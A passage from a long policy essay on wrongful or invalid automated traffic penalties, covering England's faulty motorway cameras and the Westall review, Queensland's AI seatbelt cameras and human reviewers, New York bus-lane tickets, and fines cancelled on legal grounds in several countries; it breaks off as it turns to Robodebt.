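In the Lords debate on the technical fault, several peers brought up older complaints. Lord Geddes said he had been caught doing 60 in a temporary 50 limit on a clear day, and asked the minister to stop highway authorities from abusing these limits. Lord Clarke, who drives up the M1 twice a week, wondered whether some authorities used variable limits to raise money. Neither complaint was about cameras lagging behind signs. This is what one would expect if a visible error reopens the whole question of an authority's legitimacy, as Bottoms and Tankebe's idea of a continuing dialogue implies. But peers are a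 small and untypical group, and they probably complained about speed limits before 2025 too.

The official safety figures don't yet show the effect of idle cameras. The *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the SRN* (2026), from the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which monitors National Highways, explicitly excludes the camera fault. It covers 2024, before the data stopped, so it could not have shown that effect anyway.

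*Speed cameras*, from CIHT, a professional body for highway engineers, cites a 2023 College of Policing review that pooled many studies and found that cameras reduce collisions that cause injury or death. It is hard to say how much of that benefit England lost. Drivers can't tell whether a camera above the road is sending data to the police, National Highways paid for extra patrols, and police still had mobile and average-speed cameras. But Chris Ames, a blogger and persistent critic of National Highways, points out that smart motorways, the stretches with variable limits, depend on drivers obeying the signs. The same cameras can also enforce the red X signs that close a lane, for example when a car has broken down in it.

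The government's timing happened to create a good test of whether withholding the news kept drivers safer. The cameras were idle from 17 October 2025, and they stayed idle after drivers learned of this on 15 December. National Highways records traffic speeds with sensors in its roads, so it could compare the 154 sites with the other cameras before and after the announcement. If speeds at the affected sites rose only after 15 December, ministers were right to worry about the announcement. If they never rose, withholding the news did not make the roads safer.

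### The Westall review

In January 2026 Alexander appointed Tracey Westall to find out what had gone wrong. Westall was a non-executive director of the Department for Transport, according to the terms of reference in the department's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue*. She was therefore independent of National Highways but not of the department, whose ministers had decided to keep quiet. Victoria's commissioner, by contrast, did not sit on the board of the department that ran the cameras.

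The government published her report on 17 November 2026. The Daily Mail reported that ministers had held it since July, and that critics accused them of releasing it on a day when Westminster was busy with a report on youth unemployment. It was the second time in the affair that ministers had chosen when the public would hear bad news, and they had given a reason only for the first. This time they may have wanted to wait for the results of the camera tests.

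Westall found that National Highways had missed ten opportunities to get the problem under control between the first report and the public announcement. *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026) quotes her list of causes, which includes "voices not heard", wrong assumptions about the problem's cause and scale, limited use of data, and a failure to follow the company's own crisis procedures. Westall also wrote that senior leadership had not taken ownership "as swiftly and decisively as it should have".

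The timeline is consistent with wrong assumptions about scale. Eight months after its first warning, National Highways was still describing a problem on the M5, although the same model of camera was in use in 22 police force areas. When one unit of a standard device gives a faulty reading, its operator should ask whether the others do too. Victoria's Department of Justice asked that question about the cameras on the Hume and had checked the fines most at risk within a weekend. National Highways could have answered the same question from records it already had, which it later used to find the 2,650 errors.

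In Baltimore, the main obstacle was an incentive to issue tickets, or at least officials and contractors who stood to lose by finding errors. Westall's list describes a more ordinary problem, in which a warning reached the company but nobody was responsible for acting on it. The two can look the same to a driver whose complaint goes unanswered. None of the findings Ames quotes deals with the ministers' own silence between October and December, although Hendy had told the Lords that the review would look at the time between first knowledge and public action.

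Nick Harris, the chief executive of National Highways, announced his resignation in January 2026, soon after the review began. Ames presents the camera fault as having forced him out, but offers no evidence beyond the timing. By April the company had an interim chief executive, Nick Joyce, and was about to start looking for a permanent replacement. The chair, Gareth Rhys Williams, told MPs the search might take four to six months, according to the Transport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Laurence Turner, a member of the committee, asked him why National Highways did not publish the minutes of its board meetings, as several other transport bodies do. Rhys Williams said it had not come up before. Published minutes might not have revealed the fault any sooner, but they would let outsiders see when the board first discussed it.

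### Losing type approval

Type approval, which lets courts accept a camera's readings as evidence, is quite narrow. The *Radar Speed Measuring Device Approval 2008* (2008), an order under the Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988, approved an earlier camera in the HADECS family as a type of radar device for detecting speeding offences. The 2025 fault was in how the camera and the sign worked together. Hendy told the Lords that the authorities check and audit enforcement cameras, and that the problem came from the interaction of two systems. Such a fault can lead to wrong accusations even when each system passes its own test.

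In his statement on 17 November 2026, which Ames quotes, Madders said that tests of the cameras had found "a potential further issue with how these cameras may activate in specific circumstances". This issue came from the same 2019 upgrade. The Home Office had decided to revoke the cameras' type approval. Jervis (2026) explained in *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* that this in effect made them unusable for catching speeding drivers. National Highways said it was ending its arrangement with the supplier, Verra Mobility, to use the cameras for enforcement, and was considering its legal options.

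The possible second fault may not have caused any wrongful penalties, but it undermines the government's earlier reassurance. In December 2025 ministers could argue, as Victoria had after the Hume errors, that they knew the cause and could therefore find every victim. That argument holds only if there is one cause. The figure of 2,650 covers only errors from the delay between cameras and signs, so if the second fault is real, somebody will have to search the records again. The police chiefs' decision to drop even the cases that looked sound now seems wise.

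Revocation is a stronger remedy than any in Baltimore or Victoria. Baltimore's own officials decided when its cameras were fit to restart, and Victoria's commissioner could only make recommendations. In England, the Home Office, which is not responsible for the roads, took the cameras out of use, and National Highways could not overrule it. That should somewhat reassure drivers who suspect that the authorities protect their own equipment, though nobody has asked them. However, the Home Office took 22 months from the first warning to act, and in December 2025 it had already approved a fix for the same cameras.

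It also leaves a gap on the roads. Contract milestones on Contracts Finder, the government's procurement site, allowed 672 days from the first meeting to type approval for one unnamed National Highways enforcement product. On that schedule, a replacement started from scratch in November 2026 would be ready in autumn 2028. The company could probably move faster with a model that already has approval.

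National Highways also lacks some of the expertise it needs. In a work order for 2026–27, listed by Stotles as *S30132 HOTA (26-27)*, it bought in specialist help on type approval that was "not available internally". Hiring specialists is reasonable, but someone at the company has to know enough about the cameras to take a driver seriously when he says that the sign had already changed. Westall found that National Highways had a limited strategic understanding of its technology. Calo and Citron feared a similar problem in agencies that hand decisions to systems they can't explain.

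## Cameras that use image recognition: Queensland and New York

England's motorway cameras measured a speed and compared it with a limit, but other cameras rely on software to interpret a picture. The software judges whether the object in a driver's hand is a phone, whether a seatbelt runs over the shoulder or under the arm, or whether a parked car is blocking a bus lane. It learned to do this from large numbers of example pictures, a technique called machine learning. No second sensor confirms its answer, so the main safeguard is a person who looks at the same picture.

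*Harnessing AI* (Brown and Raj, 2026) reports that in 2021 Queensland became the first place in the world to use cameras to detect both phone and seatbelt offences. Official state figures show how much work the human reviewers do.

### From 208 million assessments to 114,000 fines

A Queensland camera photographs each passing vehicle in infrared light, and roadside software flags pictures that may show an offence. The system deletes the rest, according to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024). Staff at the supplier, Acusensus, check the flagged pictures and pass the likely offences to the Queensland Revenue Office. Two people there review each case before the office issues a fine.

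The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the number of cases at each stage in 2024. The last column is calculated from those figures.

| Who or what examines the case | Cases examined | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside software | 208.4 million | 98.7% |
| Supplier's staff | 2.7 million | 94.9% |
| Revenue office staff | 137,000 | 16.8% |
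| Fines issued | 114,000 | |

The software may assess one photograph twice, once for a phone and once for a seatbelt, so the 208.4 million assessments cover fewer vehicles, perhaps about half as many. The 114,000 fines include some that the authorities later withdrew.

Reviewers rejected almost 2.6 million of the 2.7 million flags, or 23 for every fine. Without reviewers, the flags would have produced 2.7 million fines, worth about A$3.4 billion at the current seatbelt fine of A$1,251. All of Queensland's traffic cameras together brought in A$445 million in 2024–25, according to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Camera Detected Offence Program*.

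Without reviewers, though, Queensland would presumably set the software to flag only the more suspicious pictures, which would produce fewer false flags but miss more offences. Operators of such systems can usually adjust this threshold. The auditors explain that sending the supplier's staff so many pictures lets them check more of the software's work while its accuracy improves.

The software is also more accurate than a 96 per cent rejection rate suggests. Only about one assessment in 1,800 ended in a fine, so almost everyone assessed was innocent. Even if every rejected flag was a mistake, the software wrongly flagged only about 1.2 per cent of the innocent cases. Brown and Raj cite foreign studies of similar systems with accuracy between 91.9 and 98.9 per cent. At Queensland's volume, 98.9 per cent accuracy would still mean about 2.3 million mistakes a year. When offences are this rare,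 a camera that fined drivers without human review would need to be far more accurate than any of these systems.

### Errors that may survive the review

The rejections show that reviewers catch false flags, but not how many of the 114,000 fines were wrong. If the two groups of reviewers together caught 999 of every 1,000 false flags, about 2,600 would still get through, and roughly one fine in 44 would be wrong. Nobody has published the real figure. The transport department audits the software every week, but the auditors describe this as a check that its results agree with human assessments, so it would miss any mistake that the software and the reviewers both make.

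Brown and Raj, of Bond University in Queensland, think such mistakes are likely with seatbelts. Nearly three-quarters of the state's seatbelt fines are for a belt worn incorrectly, which is harder to see than a missing one. In infrared pictures, sunlight can whiten the passenger's side, and a dark belt may look the same as a dark coat. A scarf or hijab can hide the belt completely. Belts also lie differently on people who are short, pregnant or overweight.

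The reviewers follow "business rules" that the state has not published. Brown and Raj say that reviewers who can't see the belt going over the shoulder assume that it is under the arm. If so, an unclear picture counts against the driver, when it ought to end the case. Their evidence is limited because it comes partly from pictures that drivers posted on social media, and people are more likely to post an unclear picture than a clear one. The state could settle the question by publishing the rules.

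Challenging a fine is difficult because the law presumes that the camera was working correctly, and a driver who disputes the image in court and loses may have to pay for the supplier's engineers to travel from Melbourne. Brown and Raj, citing a commentator, put that cost at A$8,000 to A$12,000. Drivers may plead guilty to avoid this risk, so the number of guilty pleas is weak evidence of how often the cameras are right.

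Some drivers also lost the chance to explain themselves, which the English drivers Helen Wells studied had missed so much. At Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025) on the audit, the committee's chair, James Lister, described constituents with medical reasons for not wearing a seatbelt. For decades they had kept a doctor's letter in the glove box, and police officers had accepted it. When the cameras arrived, the software correctly detected that these drivers had no belt on, but they were fined without a chance to explain why, and they learned that the authorities now required a different form.

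The auditors found that the programme had clear responsibilities, regular meetings with the supplier and several layers of review. But a year after the state began to require an ethical risk assessment for every AI system, the transport department had not done one for these cameras. An earlier assessment had recommended regular public reporting of the programme's results, but the department's own privacy assessment noted in 2024 that nobody was doing this. The department agreed to carry out the risk assessment. The state also promised to make its standard assessment compulsory, with a target date of the fourth quarter of 2026. That could improve how the department manages the cameras, but it would not require anyone to publish an error rate. In May 2026 Brown and Raj reported that there were still no public figures on false positives.

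### The double penalty points of 2023

In September 2023 Queensland admitted that it had given 1,842 drivers too many penalty points over the previous 22 months. This was the state's best-known camera failure, but it was unrelated to image recognition.

Queensland doubles the demerit points for certain offences when a driver commits a second one within a year. Drivers are also responsible for their passengers' seatbelts, but those points double only if the passenger is under 16, according to the Queensland Government's *Double demerit points*. Until November 2021 only police officers enforced this rule, and they could find out a passenger's age at the roadside. When cameras took over part of the enforcement, the system doubled the points without knowing the passenger's age. At the current four points per offence, a driver with two offences in a year could get 12 points instead of eight.

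The software correctly detected the loose seatbelts, and the fines were correct. The mistake came afterwards, when the system applied the penalty rule. Reviewers could not have prevented it by examining the pictures more closely, because their job was to decide whether there had been an offence. England's camera fault was of the same kind.

According to the Queensland Government's *Urgent review commissioned into Camera Detected Offence Program* (2023), 121 drivers were serving a suspension when the department discovered the fault, and another 505 had already served one they did not deserve. More than 800 others had completed or were still serving a good driving behaviour period, which restricts a driver for 12 months.

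The department found the fault itself while analysing offences, and the government announced it two days after the transport minister, Mark Bailey, heard about it. Bailey apologised, and the department corrected the system, set up a hotline and promised to reverse the extra points. In *Camera Detected Offence Program*, Bailey (2023) told Parliament that by 12 September the department had contacted or tried to contact all 121 suspended drivers and was using legal advice to work out how to reissue their licences.

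This was much quicker than England's eleven months, and the department looked for the people it had wronged instead of waiting for complaints. But the announcement told suspended drivers not to drive until the department had dealt with their cases, although it already knew which suspensions were wrong. It did not mention compensation for the 505 people who had wrongly lost their licences. Bailey also announced an independent review by the consultancy Pinnacle QM, which he expected to finish within months. The government does not appear to have published the result.

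Many people probably misunderstood what had failed. The government's announcement described a design fault in "the mobile phone and seatbelt camera system". Barton, in *Camera glitch leaves drivers incorrectly suspended*, a news agency story, reported that almost 2,000 people had been "incorrectly fined". Information Age's *AI seatbelt camera wrongly fined 1,842 drivers* blamed the AI in its headline. Brown and Raj cite that article to support their statement that many drivers are challenging the cameras' accuracy. An error in an ordinary points rule has thus become evidence against image recognition. A clearer announcement would have said that the cameras had worked correctly and that the department had programmed the penalty wrongly, though this would have put more of the blame on the department.

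### New York's bus-lane tickets

In New York the software itself lacked information it needed. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's buses, mounts cameras behind their windscreens to catch vehicles that block bus lanes and stops. The city's transport department reviews the cases and issues the tickets. NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations* reported that cameras on two routes, the M79 in Manhattan and the Bx35 in the Bronx, had mistakenly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles, more than 870 of which were parked legally.

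The errors had two causes. On East 79th Street, stretches where parking is legal interrupt the bus lane, and nobody had programmed them into the cameras' map. Both routes were also still in the 60-day warning period that state law requires when enforcement begins on a new route, according to Mass Transit's *MTA activates Automated Camera Enforcement on 14 bus routes across New York*, but the system was issuing fines. The 870 tickets to legally parked vehicles were wrongful penalties. Most of the other 2,900 or so may have gone to drivers who were blocking buses, but those tickets were invalid because the warning period had not ended.

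The two faults made each other worse. The MTA's spokesman, Tim Minton, said that one purpose of the warning period is to find such problems before anyone has to pay. If it had worked, the people parked on East 79th Street would have received puzzling letters instead of fines. One of them, George Han, received about ten tickets. City of New York's *MTA bus camera violations* lists the scale adopted in August 2024, on which fines rise from $50 for a first offence to $250 for the fifth and each later one, so ten tickets in a year would come to $2,000.

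The MTA said it had reversed all 3,800 tickets and was refunding anyone who had paid. As in Victoria in 2004, the refunds included drivers who had broken the rules, and nobody had to apply. This was easy because the authorities knew which two routes were affected and the sums were small.

The transport department gave a much less satisfactory account of its review. It said a person checks every ticket from the city's traffic cameras, which issue more than 40,000 a day. If each check took nine seconds, as it did for Baltimore's police officers, the checks would take more than 100 hours a day. The department declined to say how many people do this work, or how they had missed that hundreds of ticketed cars were legally parked. Another driver, Johnatan Cuji, said the picture on his ticket showed him parked before the line where the bus lane began. Hayden AI, which made the cameras, referred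 questions to the MTA.

The errors did not slow the programme. *ACE In The Hole* (Streetsblog New York City, 2025) reported that bus cameras had produced more than 400,000 tickets in five months. By the summer of 2025 they were operating in all five boroughs, according to the MTA. The 3,800 errors are less than 1 per cent of those tickets, but that share is a poor measure of the cameras' accuracy because it counts only the errors that came to light on two routes. *MTA Rejected Bus Camera Violations* (reports.jehiah.cz) sorts the public data on rejected cases into missing vehicle records, exempt vehicles and technical problems, with no category for a car that was parked legally. Reviewers may reject such cases without recording them there, so outsiders can't tell how many false flags they catch.

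### Violations that reviewers wrongly rejected

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a valid case. The city's elected financial watchdog looked for such mistakes in a different programme, the speed cameras near New York's schools. The contractor was Verra Mobility, which supplied England's withdrawn cameras and, under its old name, American Traffic Solutions, won Baltimore's speed-camera contract in 2017. Its staff reviewed each speeding event first and rejected more than a third in 2022. City employees then checked the events Verra's staff had accepted.

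The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation’s Speed Camera* (2024) examined 195 of the roughly 425,000 events that Verra rejected in six weeks of late 2022, and found problems with 23, or almost 12 per cent. Verra had wrongly rejected 12, including one where it mistook a postal vehicle for an ambulance or fire engine and four where it recorded that there was no vehicle in a picture that showed one. It had no records to support its decision on the other 11 of the 23.

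None of the sampled events had led to a ticket, so all 12 proven mistakes favoured drivers. The result does not show that 12 per cent of New York's speeding tickets are wrong. The auditors also concluded that the city issued its tickets accurately, but none of the tests they list involved rechecking a sample of issued tickets, so the audit is better evidence about speeding drivers who were not ticketed than about drivers who were ticketed wrongly.

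Mistakes in a driver's favour seldom lead to complaints. In New York, a city employee might notice if Verra's staff wrongly accepted an event, but nobody checked the events they rejected. The city could not see the pictures of those events, and Verra deleted them after 45 days. The city paid Verra per camera, which removed the incentive to issue bad tickets that Xerox had in Baltimore but gave Verra little reason to avoid rejecting valid cases.

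Letting some speeding drivers go may be justified to protect innocent ones, as it was in Victoria, but rejecting events can also make enforcement unequal. In the first half of 2023, Verra rejected more than a million events because the number plate was missing, temporary or obscured. Some drivers cover their plates on purpose. A resident who pays his fines has a fair complaint if a neighbour avoids them by taping over a plate, however accurate the camera is.

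The comptroller's report focused largely on money, estimating that the city would lose $108 million in revenue in 2023 because of the unreadable plates. The transport department replied that the cameras exist to save lives and that revenue is only a by-product. It accepted all eight recommendations, including access to the rejected pictures and regular checks on a sample of them.

### How far a human reviewer can be trusted

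Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that governments rely on human review without good evidence that it works. He examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a limit that an agency can avoid by adding a person who approves everything. Fourteen stress that officials may overrule the software. Seven require "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

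Green then reviews research finding that people in this role often defer to the computer and tend to overrule it in the wrong cases. Police officers in London believed matches from a live facial recognition system three times as often as the matches were right. American judges often detained defendants whom software had recommended releasing before trial. Green concludes that promising human review gives the public a false sense of security, helps agencies adopt systems they should have had to justify, and shifts blame from the agency and its supplier to a junior employee.

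Green's argument seems not to hold in Queensland, where reviewers rejected 96 per cent of what the software sent them. One reason may be that their task is easier. A judge can't tell by looking at a defendant whether he will commit another crime, but a reviewer can often see that a driver is holding a sandwich. Another reason is that the supplier's staff know that 19 out of 20 flags turn out to be wrong, so it would be hard for them to fall into the habit of trusting the software. Green also mentions child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overruled many of an algorithm's errors.

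If this explanation is right, human review may get worse as the software gets better, and Queensland's contract requires the supplier to keep improving accuracy. Reviewers have to look at every picture when they reject 19 out of 20, but they may soon stop looking if they accept 19 out of 20. The revenue office's staff are already closer to accepting most cases, since five out of six that reach them end in a fine. They still rejected 23,000 cases in 2024, so they were not simply approving everything.

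New York's bus lane cameras fit Green's argument better. Reviewers approved hundreds of tickets for legally parked cars, and in at least one case the picture apparently showed that the car was parked legally. Baltimore's police officers had similarly approved the ticket for Daniel Doty's stationary car. But the MTA blamed programming rather than the reviewers, and the city refused to discuss its reviewers.

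Reviewers also need the right information. In New York, a reviewer checking a photograph of a parked car had to know where parking was legal on that block and whether the warning period had ended. In Queensland, the photograph could not reliably show whether a passenger was 15 or 17. More careful review would not have solved either problem unless the authorities had also given reviewers this information.

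Officials in both places cite human review as a reason to trust the cameras, and experiments have tested whether such assurances reassure people. Green asks whether the review deserves that trust. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to publish a written justification, including evidence that the people overseeing the algorithm can do the job, and the public would have to approve it. This would be slow and may be more than a $50 parking ticket needs, but losing a licence is serious, and the evidence would be cheap to collect. Queensland could photograph volunteers wearing their seatbelts properly, in bright sun and dark coats, and add the pictures to the reviewers' queue without telling them. The share that ended in a fine would be the first public measure of how often innocent drivers are fined.

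## Fines cancelled on technical or legal grounds

Most of the New York drivers whose bus-lane tickets the city cancelled had probably blocked a bus, and most of the English drivers whose cases police dropped had probably been speeding. Their penalties were invalid but not wrongful. The difference matters for legitimacy because a driver with a wrongful penalty knows the accusation is false, while a driver with an invalid one, and the neighbours who see him get his money back, may know it is true.

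Whether a cancelled penalty was wrongful or only legally defective depends on what went wrong. If police can't show that they tested a camera properly, the driver may well have been speeding, but the police have no valid proof. If a notice names the wrong road, the driver probably did speed, but on a different road. If the speed limit had no legal force, a driver who stayed below the older, higher limit broke no law. That driver's penalty was wrongful, even though the camera was accurate and a sign showed the lower limit.

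### Ireland: two faulty cameras

In September 2026 Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits public spending, reported that faults with two fixed cameras had invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences. Cunningham reported that the fines came to hundreds of thousands of euro and that the authorities also removed penalty points. At the standard €160 each, 2,700 fines would total about €430,000.

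For a month in 2025, notices from a fixed camera on the N25 road in County Kilkenny gave the wrong location because somebody had entered it incorrectly. According to South East Radio, the Garda, Ireland's police force, noticed the error on 30 June, corrected it immediately and revoked all 914 notices issued since 30 May. By then 184 drivers had paid, and 128 of those had received penalty points. The recorded speeds were presumably right, but a driver who doesn't know where he was accused of speeding can't easily contest the notice.

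If this camera is one of the two in the auditor's report, it accounts for about a third of the cancelled offences, and the "camera defects" in Cunningham's headline would include a typing mistake. Queensland's error over penalty points became a story about faulty AI in a similar way.

The auditor's findings also came during an argument about how many drivers the cameras were catching. In July 2026 the justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, had asked officials to investigate why two locations had so many detections, according to *30,000 speeding offences from single camera an 'aberration', says minister* (McNally, 2026). The Irish Times' *Annual revenue for GoSafe speed camera operator surges towards €30m* (2026) put the fines from a camera in Mayo at €40,000 a week and those from one in Kilkenny at €32,000. The Kilkenny figure equals 200 fines a week, which is close to the N25 camera's rate of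 faulty notices, so it is probably the same camera. Drivers who already suspect a camera is there to make money may not care much whether it issues too many notices or only puts the wrong location on them.

### South Australia: cameras the police had not tested properly

In November 2026 South Australia Police withdrew 8,000 speeding fines worth A$4.7 million, or almost A$590 each, because mobile cameras across the state did not comply with requirements. Cedar News' *Technical issue leads SA Police to withdraw 8,000 speeding fines* (2026) does not identify the requirements or the person who noticed the breach.

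According to *Grounds for withdrawal of expiation notices* in South Australia's Law Handbook, a driver who has paid a fine that is later withdrawn may be entitled to a refund, depending on the ground for withdrawal. A fault in the police's own testing is not one of the four main grounds it lists, which are that the driver did not receive the notice, did not commit the offence, has an excuse or suffers from a cognitive impairment.

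In 2020 a motorist, David Woolmer, challenged his conviction in South Australia, where police had been testing red-light cameras by driving through green lights, partly because their technicians were not authorised to drive through red ones. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction on 2 October. InDaily's *20 Adelaide intersections to close by Friday* (2020) reported that the police commissioner, Grant Stevens, said the ruling left police no option but to test the cameras to the letter of the law. Officers then closed junctions and drove through red lights at all 134 cameras. The Canberra Times reported that police did not appeal and withdrew unpaid fines issued before 8 October. Drivers who had paid promptly were therefore worse off than those who had ignored the notice.

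Four months later the police dropped 153 court cases and cancelled 56 suspended notices against truck and bus drivers at Leawood Gardens, on the South Eastern Freeway. The police maintained that they had tested the camera correctly but admitted that they had not kept the test records properly, according to Fully Loaded's *Sapol SE Freeway fines backdown over testing process*. The penalties on that road were severe. One driver caught four times in one day stood to lose his licence for up to eight years, according to the South Australian Hansard (2021), the record of parliamentary debates.

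In an earlier case about hand-held laser speed guns, Justice David Peek criticised the same police force for not changing its testing after a 2016 verdict. He thought the police were willing to "accept the odd setback" in court because this cost less than fixing the system, webBikeWorld reported. That may be unfair in the case of the red-light cameras, where the police seem to have believed that a green-light test was good enough. But his point about cost applies to any agency that loses only the cases drivers contest.

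### Signs and speed limits without legal force

The Philadelphia Parking Authority refunded more than $1.2 million to over 12,000 drivers because of a problem with signs on North Broad Street, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia Parking Authority refunds more than $1 million in speed camera violations*. The average refund was about $100, roughly the price of one ticket. The drivers had a stronger claim if the city had misled them by not properly posting the speed limit than if it had only failed to warn them of a camera, since in that case they still knew the limit.

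In Queenstown, New Zealand, police issued 113 fines between May 2024 and November 2026 for exceeding 60 km/h on part of Gorge Road. The national transport agency had never approved the 60 km/h signs, so the legal limit was still 80. According to New Zealand Police's *Over 100 infringement notices due to be cancelled, Queenstown* (2026), officers had enforced the posted limit "in good faith". The police apologised, promised to cancel and refund every fine, including those already passed to the Ministry of Justice, and told drivers to call if they had no letter by 1 December. Calling helps anyone missing from the police's list, whereas the English guidance told drivers to wait.

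These were ordinary police notices, with no mention of a camera. London had the same problem on a far larger scale. In October 2023 Transport for London cut the speed limit on part of the A20 between Sidcup and Swanley from 70 and 50 mph to 40 mph because of surface-water flooding. The lower limit lasted a year, and the Metropolitan Police sent drivers more than 60,000 notices of intended prosecution, KentOnline reported. That is about 165 a day. So many offences suggest that drivers had not noticed the new limit or saw no reason for it, as when 991 drivers broke a lowered limit in 73 minutes at Keilor Park Drive in Victoria.

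Thomas Turrell, a Conservative member of the London Assembly, claimed that TfL had put up signs 450 mm wide where the rules required 900 mm. TfL strongly denied this (Visavadia, 2025, *Thousands of drivers could receive compensation for faulty road traffic sign*). The law firm Gepp Solicitors gives the minimum as 750 mm, but 450 mm signs would fail either standard.

A more serious complaint was that TfL had not published the order creating the limit. In February 2025 the Assembly's motion *Sidcup bypass speed limits need to be investigated* (2025) noted allegations of this and called for an independent investigation. That August John Dunlop, a driver accused of breaking the limit, stood trial at Bromley magistrates' court. Gerard O'Toole, a TfL manager, testified there that he believed the authority did not have to make details of "emergency" limits public, according to Highways News' *60,000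 speeding convictions could be overturned if driver wins TfL case*. Breaking such an order is a criminal offence, but drivers can't check an order that hasn't been published, as they can a small sign.

By November 2026 a court had found the 40 mph limit on the A20 invalid, putting in doubt 66,000 fines of £100 and three points each, according to *Court finds A20 40mph limit was invalid, putting 66,000 fines in doubt*, BriefTea's summary of a GB News story. Weston (2026) reported in *'This could not be simpler'* that campaigners told the mayor, Sadiq Khan, to prove that £6 million in fines was lawful.

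The £6 million seems to come from multiplying 60,000 notices by £100, so it is only a rough guide. Some notices probably never led to a fine. But a driver still doing the old 70 mph would have been 30 over the new limit, and under police guidelines would have had to go to court, where fines can be much higher than £100. Some drivers also faced losing their licences or jobs.

The ruling's effect on the other drivers is less clear. If it came from the magistrates' court, it does not bind other courts, and each driver might have to bring their own case unless the authorities concede. On 5 November, 21 months after first calling for an independent investigation, the Assembly repeated the call in *A20 temporary speed limits need investigating* (2026).

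### Colorado Springs: the wrong amount

Police in Colorado Springs announced in September 2026 that they had wrongly issued more than 2,000 camera citations. The drivers had been speeding, but the system charged them double after the contractor, Verra Mobility, changed its internal location codes in a July software update (Blyn, 2026, *Over 2,000 Colorado Springs speeders accidentally double-charged due to software update*). Colorado doubles camera fines in school zones, so the new codes most likely caused the system to treat ordinary streets as school zones.

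Such a penalty is partly valid, so in principle the city can correct it easily by refunding each driver the difference. South Australia Police made a similar correction after charging 3,373 companies a A$300 fee for failing to name the driver of an unregistered or uninsured vehicle. The state had abolished the fee in 2011, but police kept charging it until January 2014. They refunded more than A$1 million and regretted how long it had taken, according to SBS's *SA police refund more than $1 million*. As with the welfare software Citron described, the system still applied the old law.

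### Should speeding drivers get their money back?

In *Justice for A20 Drivers*, Turrell says he wants the authorities to refund the A20 fines and remove the points. In South Australia, the day after police began dropping the Leawood Gardens cases, Frank Pangallo of the small party SA-Best asked in parliament whether drivers who had already paid would get refunds. Western Australia's shadow minister for road safety, Julie Freeman, raised the same question in *AI Camera Fines Dropped* in September 2026, after prosecutors there had abandoned hundreds of contested AI camera cases because they saw "no reasonable prospect" of a conviction. None of the three belonged to the party in power, so they would have risked little by promising refunds.

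Their case rests on lawfulness, one of Tankebe's four parts of legitimacy. An authority may keep only the money the law allows it to take. If it never validly proved the offence, it doesn't matter whether the driver committed it. His payment is weak evidence that he did, since many people pay to avoid a day in court. Peek's remark also suggests a practical reason. If one driver in a hundred contests a fine and only those drivers get relief, the agency keeps 99 per cent of the money from a badly tested camera and has little reason to test it better.

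Authorities often keep the money, but it is harder to find anyone who openly defends doing so. According to Pangallo, South Australia's former transport minister Stephan Knoll and the police refused to apply softer truck penalties to past cases because it was too hard. That reason doesn't address whether the drivers deserved the penalties. The word "loophole" comes from Gepp Solicitors, whose article on the A20 is about small signs "helping drivers beat fines". A law firm may mean this as good news, but a resident who wants slower traffic will probably see it differently.

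A driver who runs a red light endangers people regardless of how the police tested the camera. If he gets a refund because of a testing rule, people who stopped at the light may conclude that the authorities care more about procedure than safety. Mass refunds could therefore reduce support for a camera programme among the people who most favour it. There seem to be no polls on whether this happens, or on whether refunds win anyone over.

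The strength of the objection depends on the defect. It has little force in Queenstown, or on the A20 if the limit was invalid, because a driver who kept to the old limit was not escaping the law. It is strongest for South Australia's red-light cameras, where many of the drivers probably did run the light. But even there it can't justify sorting drivers by whether they had already paid, which was convenient for the police, because those who had not paid were just as likely to have run a red light. The distinction is hard to defend whether one thinks the offence is what matters, in which case both groups should pay, or that the fines were unlawful, in which case the unpaid ones should be cancelled and the paid ones refunded.

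### Who finds the defect

The Garda found the N25 error within a month, and police in Colorado Springs found theirs within about two and a half months. An internal audit found the error involving South Australia's abolished fee, though more slowly. Each mistake could be found by comparing the location or charge in the agency's own records with the correct one. Agencies are well placed to find errors like these, and announcing them gives drivers some evidence of honesty to weigh against the evidence of incompetence.

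Agencies are much worse at finding defects in their own reading of the law than errors in their data. South Australia Police thought their green-light tests were adequate, and O'Toole thought TfL did not have to disclose its emergency limits. Checking the data would not have changed their minds. A court had to correct them, and it could do so only because a driver was willing to contest the fine, as Woolmer did, losing once before he won.

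Courts can also reach conclusions that an agency has every reason to avoid. In Croydon, south London, a High Court judge quashed the orders behind a set of low-traffic neighbourhoods, which keep through traffic out of residential streets and carry £160 penalties for drivers who enter. Highways News' *High Court judge orders end to Croydon’s ‘unlawful’ LTNs* reported the judge's finding that the council's dominant purpose in making the schemes permanent was to safeguard the revenue. Victoria's auditors had found good evidence that the state's cameras were not there to raise money, but the Croydon ruling shows that suspicions about revenue are sometimes correct. An internal review would have been unlikely to reach the same finding.

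The Irish auditor's report gave the public a total that drivers could not have worked out from separate announcements about particular roads. An auditor can also ask about money already paid, which a court hearing one driver's case usually won't.

The way a defect comes to light probably affects how people see the refund. New Zealand's police admitted the mistake, apologised and promised to refund everyone without waiting for claims. TfL denied the complaint about its signs and defended its secrecy in court, so a refund now would look as if its critics had forced it. However, the New Zealand police had only 113 fines to refund, and doing the same for 66,000 would have been much harder.

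## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal: when the harm is severe

A refund makes up for most of what a driver loses to a wrongful $40 fine, but for much less of what someone loses by going without food to pay a debt she never owed. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,100 each, through an automated scheme known as Robodebt. In the Netherlands, the tax authority ordered tens of thousands of parents to repay childcare benefits, often for whole years, and many could not.

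Robodebt did not use machine learning. The Dutch authority used a machine-learning model to choose whom to check, but in both countries most of the damage came from rules that treated discrepancies as debts.

### How income averaging creates a debt

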